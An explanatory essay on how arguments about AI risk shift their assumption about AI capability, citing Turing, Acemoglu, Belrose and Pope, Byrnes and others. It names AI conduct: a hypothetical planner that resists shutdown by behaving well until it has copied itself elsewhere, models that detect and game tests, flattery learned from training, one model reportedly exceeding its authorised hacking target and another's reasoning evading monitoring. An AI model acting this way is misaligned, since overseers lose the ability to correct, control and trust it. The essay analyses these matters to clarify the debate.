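# Arguing about hypothetical future AI using properties of today's systems

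## What does it mean for an argument to change its capability assumption?

Much of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns hypothetical systems far more capable than today's. People argue over what such a system would do and whether anyone could stop it. Because they can observe only today's AI, they keep using facts about it in their reasoning. Sometimes those facts are relevant. But sometimes people change their assumption about the system's capabilities partway through the argument without noticing. They start treating it as no more capable than a current product, or they credit it with an ability they hadn't assumed at the start. Both sceptics about AI risk and people who worry about it make this mistake.

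In the simplest case, A asks B to suppose that someone builds an AI that plans better than any human, and asks whether it could take control of a country against the wishes of its people. B accepts the assumption. A adds that such a system would foresee attempts to switch it off. B replies that it still couldn't take over, because chatbots lose track of long tasks and, when given a week-long project, forget within days what the project was.

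| Step in the conversation | AI under discussion at that step |
|---|---|
| A asks B to suppose an AI | A machine that out-plans every human |
| B agrees to suppose it | The same machine |
| A says it would foresee a shutdown | The same machine (foresight is part of planning) |
| B says it still could not take over | The same machine |
| B says chatbots lose track of long tasks | Commercial software that plans worse than a competent office manager |

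B changes the capability assumption between the last two claims. B's conclusion is about A's planner, but the evidence is about commercial software, and B doesn't connect the two.

Whether B is right about chatbots hardly matters, because even if every chatbot in the world failed at every long task, B would still need to give A a reason to think that a machine that out-plans everyone would fail at them too. B's remark is also somewhat dated. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes systems that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. B could still find support for some version of the remark in the company's November figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour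 research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of a trained model).

### The terms

The chatbots B has in mind run on large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to be useful. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though writers set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is well beyond that. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures against a rush to build it, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an older wording, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and includes general wisdom and social skills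 among the fields. Alignment is separate from ability, and is the extent to which an AI uses its abilities in line with what people intend and value.

A's planner is less than a superintelligence on either wording, because A mentioned only planning. B has therefore conceded less than someone who assumes a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that assuming a superintelligence already means assuming abilities far beyond human ones in strategic planning, memory and persuasion, among other things. Someone who granted all that and then objected that the system has a poor memory would contradict themselves. B granted only planning, but it is hard to see how anything could out-plan every human while forgetting what it was planning, so B comes very close to the same contradiction. B could, however, without taking anything back, argue that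 A's planner would be unpersuasive.

A's question depends on a conditional, "if P, then Q". P, the antecedent, is "someone builds an AI that out-plans every human". Q, the consequent, is "that AI could take control". Treating P as a supposition means accepting it for the sake of argument, so B can think P absurd and still reason about what would follow from it. To show that the conditional fails, B has to describe a case in which P is true and Q is false. Today's chatbots are a case in which both are false, so they don't refute the conditional. B needs a fact that would still hold if P were true (a *cotenable* fact, in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term), and forgetfulness is unlikely to be one.

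An argument's capability premise is its stated or unstated assumption about what the AI under discussion can do. A premise shift occurs when that assumption changes without notice between two steps of the argument. This is a kind of equivocation, the fallacy of using one word in two senses, and the word is usually "AI" or "it".

Changing the imagined machine is a premise shift only if it happens without notice. A and B may change the machine as often as they like, provided they say so and recheck the steps that relied on the old one. A premise shift also doesn't show that the conclusion is false or that anyone argued in bad faith. B may well be right that the planner could not take over, perhaps because it would have no money and no way to act physically, but B hasn't given that argument.

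### Forms of the shift

B relied on a weakness of present systems, but could also have relied on their good behaviour: "Why would it take over? I use these assistants every day and they do what I ask." B would again be substituting today's chatbot for the planner, this time citing its obedience as reassurance. But B's experience is with assistants less capable than the planner in A's supposition. Assistants that could not outmaneuver their developers have had little chance to show how they would behave if they could. Their obedience might still carry over to the planner, but B would have to explain why.

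Worriers can make the corresponding mistake with present misbehaviour. A might say, "Chatbots invent references. Now imagine that with superhuman planning." Some faults come from a lack of ability. A model often invents a reference because it does not know the real one, and a more capable system might stop doing so. Other faults could have causes that greater ability would not remove. If training rewards a model for telling users what they want to hear, a more capable model may just flatter them more skilfully. A has to say which kind of fault is at issue before the example can support the argument.

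An argument can also keep the same capability but start asserting it instead of supposing it. *If the superintelligence were near fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies' ordinary commercial behaviour, such as selling advertisements, is no evidence that superintelligence is far away. The post refers to revenue that will be meaningless "when the Superintelligence arrives". A reader objected that nobody has any proof that it will arrive, and wrote "let's not pretend it's a fact." The post also discusses worlds in which AI turns out to be a normal technology, so it is less one-sided than that phrase, but the reader had a point about the "when". If B has agreed only to suppose a planner, A may conclude that people could lose control if someone builds one, but concluding that people are going to lose control treats B's supposition as agreement that one will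 be built.

In the last form, the argument assumes different abilities at different steps. B asks how A's planner would get hold of a factory, and A says it would persuade the owner. When B asks what happens if the owner refuses, A says it would break into the owner's bank account. A started with a system that could plan, then added persuasion and hacking to answer B's objections. *But AI is different*, an essay critical of such arguments, says that capability works in them as a "universal solvent", with enough intelligence removing any bottleneck. Sceptics can also change their assumptions, for example by describing a machine that is clever enough to run the economy at one step and too simple to notice the off switch at the next.

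A can sometimes fairly answer the solvent charge. If A assumed a superintelligence from the start, that assumption already included persuasion and hacking, so A has not changed it. This reply does not answer the essay's second complaint, that claims about what "sufficient" intelligence could do come from a concept of intelligence rather than from observed cases. That complaint is a reason to doubt A's conditional, or to think that nobody can learn much from so large an assumption, but it does not show that A changed the assumption.

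### Moves that resemble a shift

B could honestly have brought today's systems into the conversation, most directly by rejecting the supposition, as Newport does in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* Newport writes that people who expect superintelligence fall back on a chain in which an AI slightly smarter than humans builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still. Newport calls this "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses them from explaining how anyone would build such a machine, and says that nobody knows how to make current systems anywhere near powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on their own. Facts about current systems are relevant here because the dispute is over whether P will ever come true, and any route to P has to start from what exists. Others can answer with similar facts. For example, OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated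 AI researcher by March 2028, while adding that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

B could also have said that the capability is a long way off. Saying "not for fifty years" leaves A's conditional unchanged, but it bears on how much anyone should worry about it now. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (September 2022) separates its claims about current and future systems. It says that GPT-3, a language model of the time, had too little understanding and generality to be a significant threat to humanity's survival, and separately that humanity might someday create systems that would be.

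Or B could have argued that the capability would come without some other ability that a takeover needs. An AI can have one ability without another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released new measurements in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. B might therefore say, "I'll grant that the machine out-plans us wherever it can check its plan against a result, but not that it can judge what people will do." B would then be narrowing P openly.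 The findings describe the models of 2026, so B would still need a reason to expect the gap to last. One possible reason, from the same article, is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Such a reason is a bridge premise, a stated reason why something true of today's systems should also hold for more capable ones. Ordinary extrapolation is legitimate when it includes one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example in which the premise soon seemed to fail. Cotra works at METR and uses its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since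 2019, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Because the forecast stated its doubling rate, readers could see which assumption to revise.

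An opponent can also dispute the step from benchmark tasks to real work, as Naam (2026) does in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared projections based on METR's measure with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies, at an 80% success rate, and found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If Naam is right, a long horizon on a benchmark is weak evidence of a long horizon in real work. This objection doesn't undermine Cotra's forecast, which was about the benchmark, but it might undermine a forecast about jobs that cited the same trend.

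Some facts about the present apply to future AI only under an assumption that has nothing to do with capability. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the statements of people in the AI debate into numbered premises. Among those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, it lists the claim that developers train current systems on computers connected to the internet and, nearby, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit holes in security systems. Pairing these claims is not a premise shift, though it resembles one, because the internet connection is a fact about how companies work, not about what their models can do. It will hold for future AI if companies keep training systems this way. The study attributes part of the dispute between Yudkowsky and an opponent, who calls such arguments untestable, to a disagreement over "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence".

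### Turing's diagnosis

This habit predates today's AI systems. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950), which proposed what is now called the Turing test, has a section headed "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The objectors in it grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

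Turing observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and he suspected that most of them rest on induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that these are "necessary properties of machines in general". Turing thought the inference was "largely unconscious" and compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also suggested that many of the limits came from how little most machines could store. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare. He said that complaining that a machine could not show much variety of behaviour was just complaining that it could not store much.

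Some objectors on Turing's list grant a machine certain abilities and openly deny it another. This is legitimate and isn't a premise shift, although their arguments lack a bridge premise. A premise shift occurs when an argument denies part of what it has already granted, and Turing gives an example of this too. In his test, an interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Critics said the interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed to play the game would make mistakes on purpose. The critics had granted, for the sake of argument, a machine that was good at passing for human, but their objection assumed a machine that would answer every problem correctly even when doing so gave it away.

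Turing's diagnosis is a conjecture about psychology that he didn't test by experiment. He complained that the objectors had sampled too little of the world to call a limit necessary, which doesn't rule out all induction from existing machines. The limit on storage was the instructive case because it had a known cause and engineers were already removing it.

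## How do arguments against AI risk slip back to today's systems?

Turing's objectors could generalise only from the machines of their day. Today's sceptics about AI risk have far more capable systems and years of published tests on them, so they can say a good deal about what AI gets wrong and how fast it is improving. Most of that evidence bears on whether and when anyone will build a superintelligence. The sceptics' arguments become weaker when they use it to describe what a superintelligence would be like. The same author often does both, so how a reader judges the whole argument can depend on the wording of a sentence or two.

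### From present faults to a harmless superintelligence

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) responds to two other 2025 publications: "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi says that both depend on the same three steps. An AI redesigns itself faster and faster (an "intelligence explosion"), this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence is lethally misaligned. The paper compares each step with the record of 2023 to 2025.

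El Louadi argues against an intelligence explosion by reporting that no AI had kept improving itself without human help, that gains in experiments levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had devised every major new architecture of the period. Annual research spending also grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU comparison is weak, since gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. Still, this is the right kind of evidence, because El Louadi, like Newport, is disputing here that anyone will build a superintelligence. Some of it has become outdated in the year since, as OpenAI's research agents show, but that doesn't mean the argument shifts its premise.

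The premise shifts to today's systems when El Louadi turns to misalignment. El Louadi writes that current models make things up, reproduce biases, flatter their users and are hard to align, and that the flattery reveals "an excessive deference to human cues", far from the "cold instrumental convergence" that pessimists predict. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost anything. Pessimists predict power-seeking in systems that could get power by trying, so they too would expect a chatbot with no such prospect to flatter people.

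El Louadi also says that catastrophic failures have become rarer by orders of magnitude, and that this trend "directly contradicts" the claim that misalignment becomes intractable "beyond a certain capability threshold". But every system in the record is, by El Louadi's own account, a "narrow" artefact well short of that threshold, so the trend doesn't contradict a claim about systems past it.

So El Louadi starts with a superintelligence and, in the passage on misalignment, draws a conclusion about it from the chatbots of 2025. In the conclusion, though, El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out later acceleration, and asks scholars only to give a low probability to catastrophe in the near term. A more charitable reading is that the four faults may be there just to show how far current models are from superintelligence. Most of the paper holds up on that reading, but the sentence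 about the threshold doesn't, because it is about what happens if someone reaches superintelligence.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, is known for a shorter version of the argument, which compares language models unfavourably with a house cat. If language models lack a cat's grasp of the physical world, they may be a poor route to human-level AI, and people who expect superintelligence from them soon are probably wrong. But the comparison doesn't answer the question of what a superintelligence would do, because a superintelligence would be more capable than a cat. One way to find out which argument a sceptic is making is to ask what would follow if a model surpassed a cat next year. If the sceptic would then start to worry, their objection was about timing.

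### Weaknesses that go out of date

AI models can quickly overcome the weaknesses cited against them, and the mathematics test FrontierMath is a well-documented case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it from unpublished problems with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, for which professors and postdoctoral researchers turned their own short research projects into problems with checkable answers. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), and Epoch warned on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath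 benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best score as 6.3%, with most leading models at zero.

The record on FrontierMath Tier 4 had risen to 13% by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later put it at 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new model. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reports that the problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, had seen earlier systems look for numerical shortcuts but found Astra's solution close to the intended one. By the end of that month, another OpenAI model had scored 100%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a tracker that uses Epoch's data.

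The scores of 2025 and 2026 don't come from quite the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so a few of the early failures may have been right answers that were marked wrong. The faulty problems can't explain much of the rise, because Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and a model given credit for all 19 faulty ones would still have scored below 50% in July 2025. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch then used for scoring, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, the reverse of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on the answers. The change also extends beyond tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6%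 credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

Suppose a sceptic had written in July 2025 that a superintelligence could never outwit its makers, because AI fails 95% of research-level mathematics problems. The argument used a fact about current systems to support a claim about a hypothetical future one, but readers could easily have missed this while the figure was true. Fourteen months later, models had saturated the test and the figure was false, although nothing about superintelligence had changed. This shows that the weakness was specific to the models of mid-2025. It doesn't prove that people worried about AI risk are right, since a system can solve problems with checkable answers and still be unable to take over anything.

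Sceptics can protect themselves by putting the date into the claim. In October 2025 Epoch published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an estimate based on many repeated runs. No later model can refute it, because "today's models" limits it to the models of that month. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Epoch's next test, which consists of 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Anyone who cites those figures should likewise give the month and the budget.

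Researchers themselves were making this mistake before chatbots were famous. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected cases in which specialists in language processing cited the failures of old models as if they were failures of current ones. In one case, a prize-winning 2020 paper cited a 2017 study by Jia and Liang for a claim about "current deep learning systems". Jia and Liang had added distracting sentences to a reading test and found that the best systems did much worse. The strongest model they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions, but by 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69.

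Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%. The lag was understandable because careful analysis takes time, but it meant that anyone who read widely would compare the strengths of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones. Developers also have much more reason to repeat a past success with each new model than a past failure, so old failures continue to be cited.

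For this reason Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it. The rule is meant for comparing past systems with present ones. It would work just as well for comparing present systems with future ones, though nobody can run a future model to check. Bowman also argued that people who think current systems barely work won't prepare for systems that work very well, and that they lose credibility with companies that can see their own products working. But he didn't think progress would fix every fault, and wrote that researchers had no reason to expect larger models to get rid of racial and gender bias.

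Some claims about what AI lacks never go out of date because they don't describe what it can do. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument on that definition, but points out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do at any task that takes place in language. A translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and translate superbly without grasping meaning in this sense. A sceptic can therefore say without contradiction that a hypothetical superintelligence "doesn't really understand", but this wouldn't limit what the machine could do, so it can't show that the machine would be harmless.

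### Present harm as a reason not to fear the future

An argument can also rely on the harm that AI already does. The economist Acemoglu (2021) begins his *Washington Post* article, *The AI we should fear is already here*, with AGI, which he describes as the point at which machines match or exceed humans in most activities, including those that need judgement and creativity. He then says that people should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". In support, he says that almost all progress so far has been on narrow tasks and that AI has nothing close to true reasoning, but he argues that it is doing damage even so. In its notice of the article, MIT News lists effects on the labour market, criminal justice and democratic politics.

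The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He summed up what he saw as the main flaw in a mocking heading, "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later", and called that inference nonsensical. He was right about the logic, since present harm, if it is evidence at all, is probably evidence of more harm later. Alexander also thought Acemoglu had picked a bad example of a visible harm, because in 2021 there was little or no sign that AI was causing unemployment. Acemoglu's own academic paper *Harms of AI* (2021) gives this some support. Its abstract says that no conclusive evidence shows the costs to be "imminent or substantial", and recommends studying them before they become hard to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence make much the same argument about its risks.

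Alexander's heading is unfair in one respect, though. The passage is about what readers should fear, which is not quite a claim about what is possible. And when Acemoglu presented *Harms of AI* that October, he defined "AI" in his slides as the current approach, in which machine learning handles narrow tasks. If he uses the word the same way in the article, then the article is about the technology of 2021 throughout, it concludes that governments should regulate that technology, and the meaning of "AI" doesn't shift. But then the article has no argument about what AI might become, and the first half of the contrast has no support. If Acemoglu meant that half as reassurance, he answered a question about AGI with a description of narrow software. Critics bring a similar charge against economists' forecasts more generally.

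A more careful version of the argument is that talk of superintelligence draws regulators' attention away from the harms AI already causes. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda et al., calls this the Distraction Argument. It doesn't need any claim about what a superintelligence would do, so it needn't involve a premise shift. It does need evidence that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other, and a reason to think that the present harms deserve more attention. That reason is difficult to give without estimating how likely and how bad the future danger is, which brings back the question about capable AI that the argument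 was meant to avoid. El Louadi offers one way around this by arguing that nobody can design rules for an entity that doesn't exist yet, which would be a reason to put the work off even if the danger were real.

Acemoglu's description of AI has changed since 2021. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that one would need to have one's "head in the sand" to think that AI was still a "stochastic parrot", a phrase for a program that strings words together without understanding them. He praised its progress in coding and mathematical proof, and he was still worried about jobs. The change doesn't weaken his case for regulation, which never depended on AI being stupid, but it does undermine any comfort that readers took from the lack of "true reasoning".

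### "We can unplug it"

Many people's first response to the idea of a dangerous AI is that somebody could just turn it off. This response relies on the fact that computers need electricity, however clever their software is. That fact is cotenable, in Goodman's sense, with A's planner from the earlier example, so B may use it freely.

The switch helps only if people realise in time that they should use it, they know where the system is running, and someone with the authority to shut it down is willing to. B can't take any of this for granted, because A's planner would have foreseen a shutdown. It could behave well until it had copies elsewhere, or until so many businesses depended on it that shutting it down would be ruinous. The argument in its usual form is a premise shift, because it begins with a superhuman planner and ends with a machine that stays in a known room and does nothing to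 avoid being shut down.

To copy itself elsewhere, an AI would have to get into other people's computers, and the assumption that software can't do that is doubtful even for current models. OpenAI labels GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and reports that, without its safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice inside well-defended web browsers. This doesn't show that Astra would try to escape, or that it could hide for long if it did.

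B could make a better argument by saying that people control the buildings, the power stations and the police, so an AI that starts with none of these would lose even if it planned perfectly. B could also argue that power takes time to accumulate, which would give people many chances to notice and step in. Swoboda and co-authors discuss a version of this second argument, which they call "Checkpoints for Intervention". In both cases, B accepts that the AI plans as well as A supposes and explains why it would still fail. These arguments might be wrong, but A can't answer them just by repeating that the AI is smarter than people.

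### From controllable models to controllable successors

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think people will probably never need an off switch for AI. In their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023), they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%. They argue largely by comparison with raising children. Parents can't read or rewrite a child's brain and must rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Belrose and Pope call AI a "white box" because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, and they conclude that developers should do better than parents.

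Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, objects that Pope and Belrose treat facts about current language models as "direct evidence" about powerful future AI. Byrnes expects powerful AI to come from a different design, "brain-like AGI", which would learn largely from reward and keep changing its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) while working on a problem. Byrnes thinks the evidence is worthless if so, and that people building such systems now are wrongly taking reassurance from the essay. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to say clearly that their essay wouldn't apply if developers trained future AI in a substantially different way. They would be conceding only that they'd need a new essay to show such AI is easy to control, not that it is hard to control.

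Strictly, Byrnes's objection is that the essay lacks a premise linking today's systems to future ones. Two machines could be equally capable and still have learned in different ways, so the objection would apply even if the essay never changed its assumption about capability. Belrose denies that the arguments need future AI to resemble a language model, and says they hold for a wide range of systems as long as developers align those systems by adjusting their internals directly. Judging who is right requires assessing each argument separately, because some depend much more than others on a system's design or level of capability.

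Of the properties of today's systems, access to the weights carries over best to future ones. Whoever runs a neural network can read and change its weights, however capable it is, at least while it stays on their computers. But they may still not understand it. Byrnes agrees that this access exists for language models, but adds that it might still take decades to satisfactorily explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

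Belrose and Pope also argue that a model couldn't keep a murderous plan secret through training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve performance, would repurpose the circuitry that held the plan. This argument works only if the plan makes the model perform worse in training than it otherwise could. Byrnes replies that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. So the argument fails for at least one kind of learner, and Byrnes thinks it would also fail for brain-like AGI.

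Capability matters most in the argument about experiments. Belrose and Pope say that developers can test a model in simulated situations as often as they like and wipe its memory each time, so that it never adapts to the tests. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning would be slightly different after each test. Another problem, which also affects language models, is that good behaviour in a simulation is informative only if the model can't detect the simulation, and a more capable model is more likely to detect it. Someone who assumes that a simulation good enough for the models of 2023 would also fool a superintelligence has changed the premise about how capable the system is.

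Readers disagreed about what level of AI capability the essay was discussing. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, considered only systems powerful enough to solve alignment completely or to kill everyone on the planet. In the comments under Byrnes's post, one reader found it unclear whether the essay was about AI much smarter than the smartest humans or about language models not much smarter than those humans, and was "very optimistic" about the second case. Another commenter connected the two cases, suggesting that if people can use human-level models effectively, there is reason to be considerably more optimistic about later systems, presumably because the human-level models could help control them.

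Read charitably, the essay is only about systems of roughly human ability that developers train by white-box methods, and it doesn't shift from future AI to today's systems. But its 1% figure covers all future AI, including systems that could recognize every test, and for those the essay needs something like the second commenter's argument connecting today's systems to future ones.

Results from two consecutive OpenAI models suggest that "control" is too broad a term for what must carry over from today's systems to future ones. OpenAI gave the models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI attributes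 this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes. An optimist who expects much more capable systems to continue the improvement in staying within limits has to explain why the decline in monitorability won't undermine the evidence for it.

Byrnes grants a premise the way a sceptic should. In one section of the reply, Byrnes assumes, "for the sake of argument", that controlling AI has an easy technical solution, and says the assumption applies only to that section. Even on that assumption, Byrnes thinks a takeover is likely, because some people will build AI with strong goals of its own anyway, for profit, on principle or out of curiosity. Belrose and Pope can dispute that prediction without arguing again about whether control is technically easy.

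### Sceptics who reject the supposition

Some sceptics who discuss present systems never accepted the premise about future AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world in roughly the way that earlier general-purpose technologies did. They openly reject the picture of a superintelligence that escapes human control, so their evidence about existing AI involves no premise shift, whether or not it is good evidence.

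Much of their evidence is about how people adopt AI rather than what models can do. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, from a person or firm deciding to adopt a product, and from the product spreading through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. They argue that this spread is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous, and draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. A hospital's caution is a property of the hospital, so it may well last when the software improves, just as companies' habit of connecting their systems to the internet may last.

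Even this argument would slip back to today's systems if Narayanan and Kapoor agreed to imagine an AI that could outwit any institution, and then answered that hospitals take years to approve new software. The imagined AI wouldn't need a hospital's approval, or could get it by deceit. If they think such an AI is far-fetched, they can reject the supposition and say that planning around it is a waste of time. Their opponents can then argue with them about how likely it is. The two camps have done some of this in a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the "AI 2027" team.

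## How do arguments for AI risk change the capability they assume?

People who worry about AI risk can come to expect something they had only asked others to suppose, or they can add or remove one of the imagined system's abilities partway through an argument. Some of the sharpest criticism of these changes comes from people who are worried themselves. They have little reason to slip back to talking about today's systems, because the imagined system is the one that worries them.

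### When "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) described the first of these faults in debates about nanotechnology. Ethicists were discussing what society should do about people who never aged and machines that read minds. Nordmann noticed that their sentences began with a technology that might be possible and ended with a consequence that "demands immediate attention". A future that looked "improbable, merely possible" at the start of the sentence was treated as inevitable by the end. He called this "foreshortening" the conditional.

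In one of Nordmann's examples, if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. He considers that conditional true and perfectly legitimate. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon enough to matter is already complicit in murder. He doesn't attribute this version to anyone, although a footnote quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey saying something similar.

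A makes the same mistake on moving from "suppose someone builds this planner" to "when the planner arrives".

Nordmann applied the criticism to AI himself. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and read it as jumping from "we can't be sure" to "the chances are equal". That seems harsh, since Bostrom was asking readers to consider a possibility. Human-level AI by 2050 is also much easier to take seriously now than it was in 2007.

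Nordmann's better point is that people should question an "if" before working out the ethics of what would follow. He contrasts nanotechnology with climate change. Some people said that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued. They then asked whether it would continue and how to stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post by someone who had met Nordmann at a workshop, reports that he wanted scientists to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible.

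The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was a distraction from the real issue. She argued that cost-benefit reasoning can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, and that ethicists who refused to speculate would leave scientific progress without guidance. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, accepted that ethics has always used thought experiments, but said that promoters of speculative ethics overlook opportunity costs. For example, ethicists were discussing mind-reading implants while mostly ignoring deep-brain stimulation, which could already alter a patient's mood or personality.

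Roache is right that a remote danger can deserve attention. But her reasoning requires weighing how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is, and an argument that has dropped its "if" leaves out the likelihood. Her reply therefore doesn't answer Nordmann's logical complaint. His complaint about wasted attention is harder to settle in general, because it depends on the probabilities and on what else ethicists could be doing.

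In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's phrase to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. In one of these, Saavedra-Rivano separates the short term from the long term at "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness", but then concedes that people disagree about whether machines could ever do so.

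The review left out blogs, books and commentaries, which by its own account dominate the debate, so it can't show that the best-known people who worry about AI risk make the same mistake. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) describes a more influential argument, in which AGI that surpasses human intelligence is "possible, if not inevitable". A reader can accept that such AGI is possible without accepting that it is inevitable, so it matters which claim the rest of the argument relies on.

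The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* proposes discussing future AI conditionally, by considering several plausible extensions of present systems and asking what each would do to society as it is now. For example, AI agents might stall for years, match a competent person at most computer work, or far surpass people at everything. An analyst can work out the consequences of each case without predicting which will happen. This works best for systems not too far from today's, and the essay treats as an open question whether radically transformative AI is close enough to them.

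### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument for AI risk changes the kind of intelligence it is talking about. In outline, the argument goes:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence could have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

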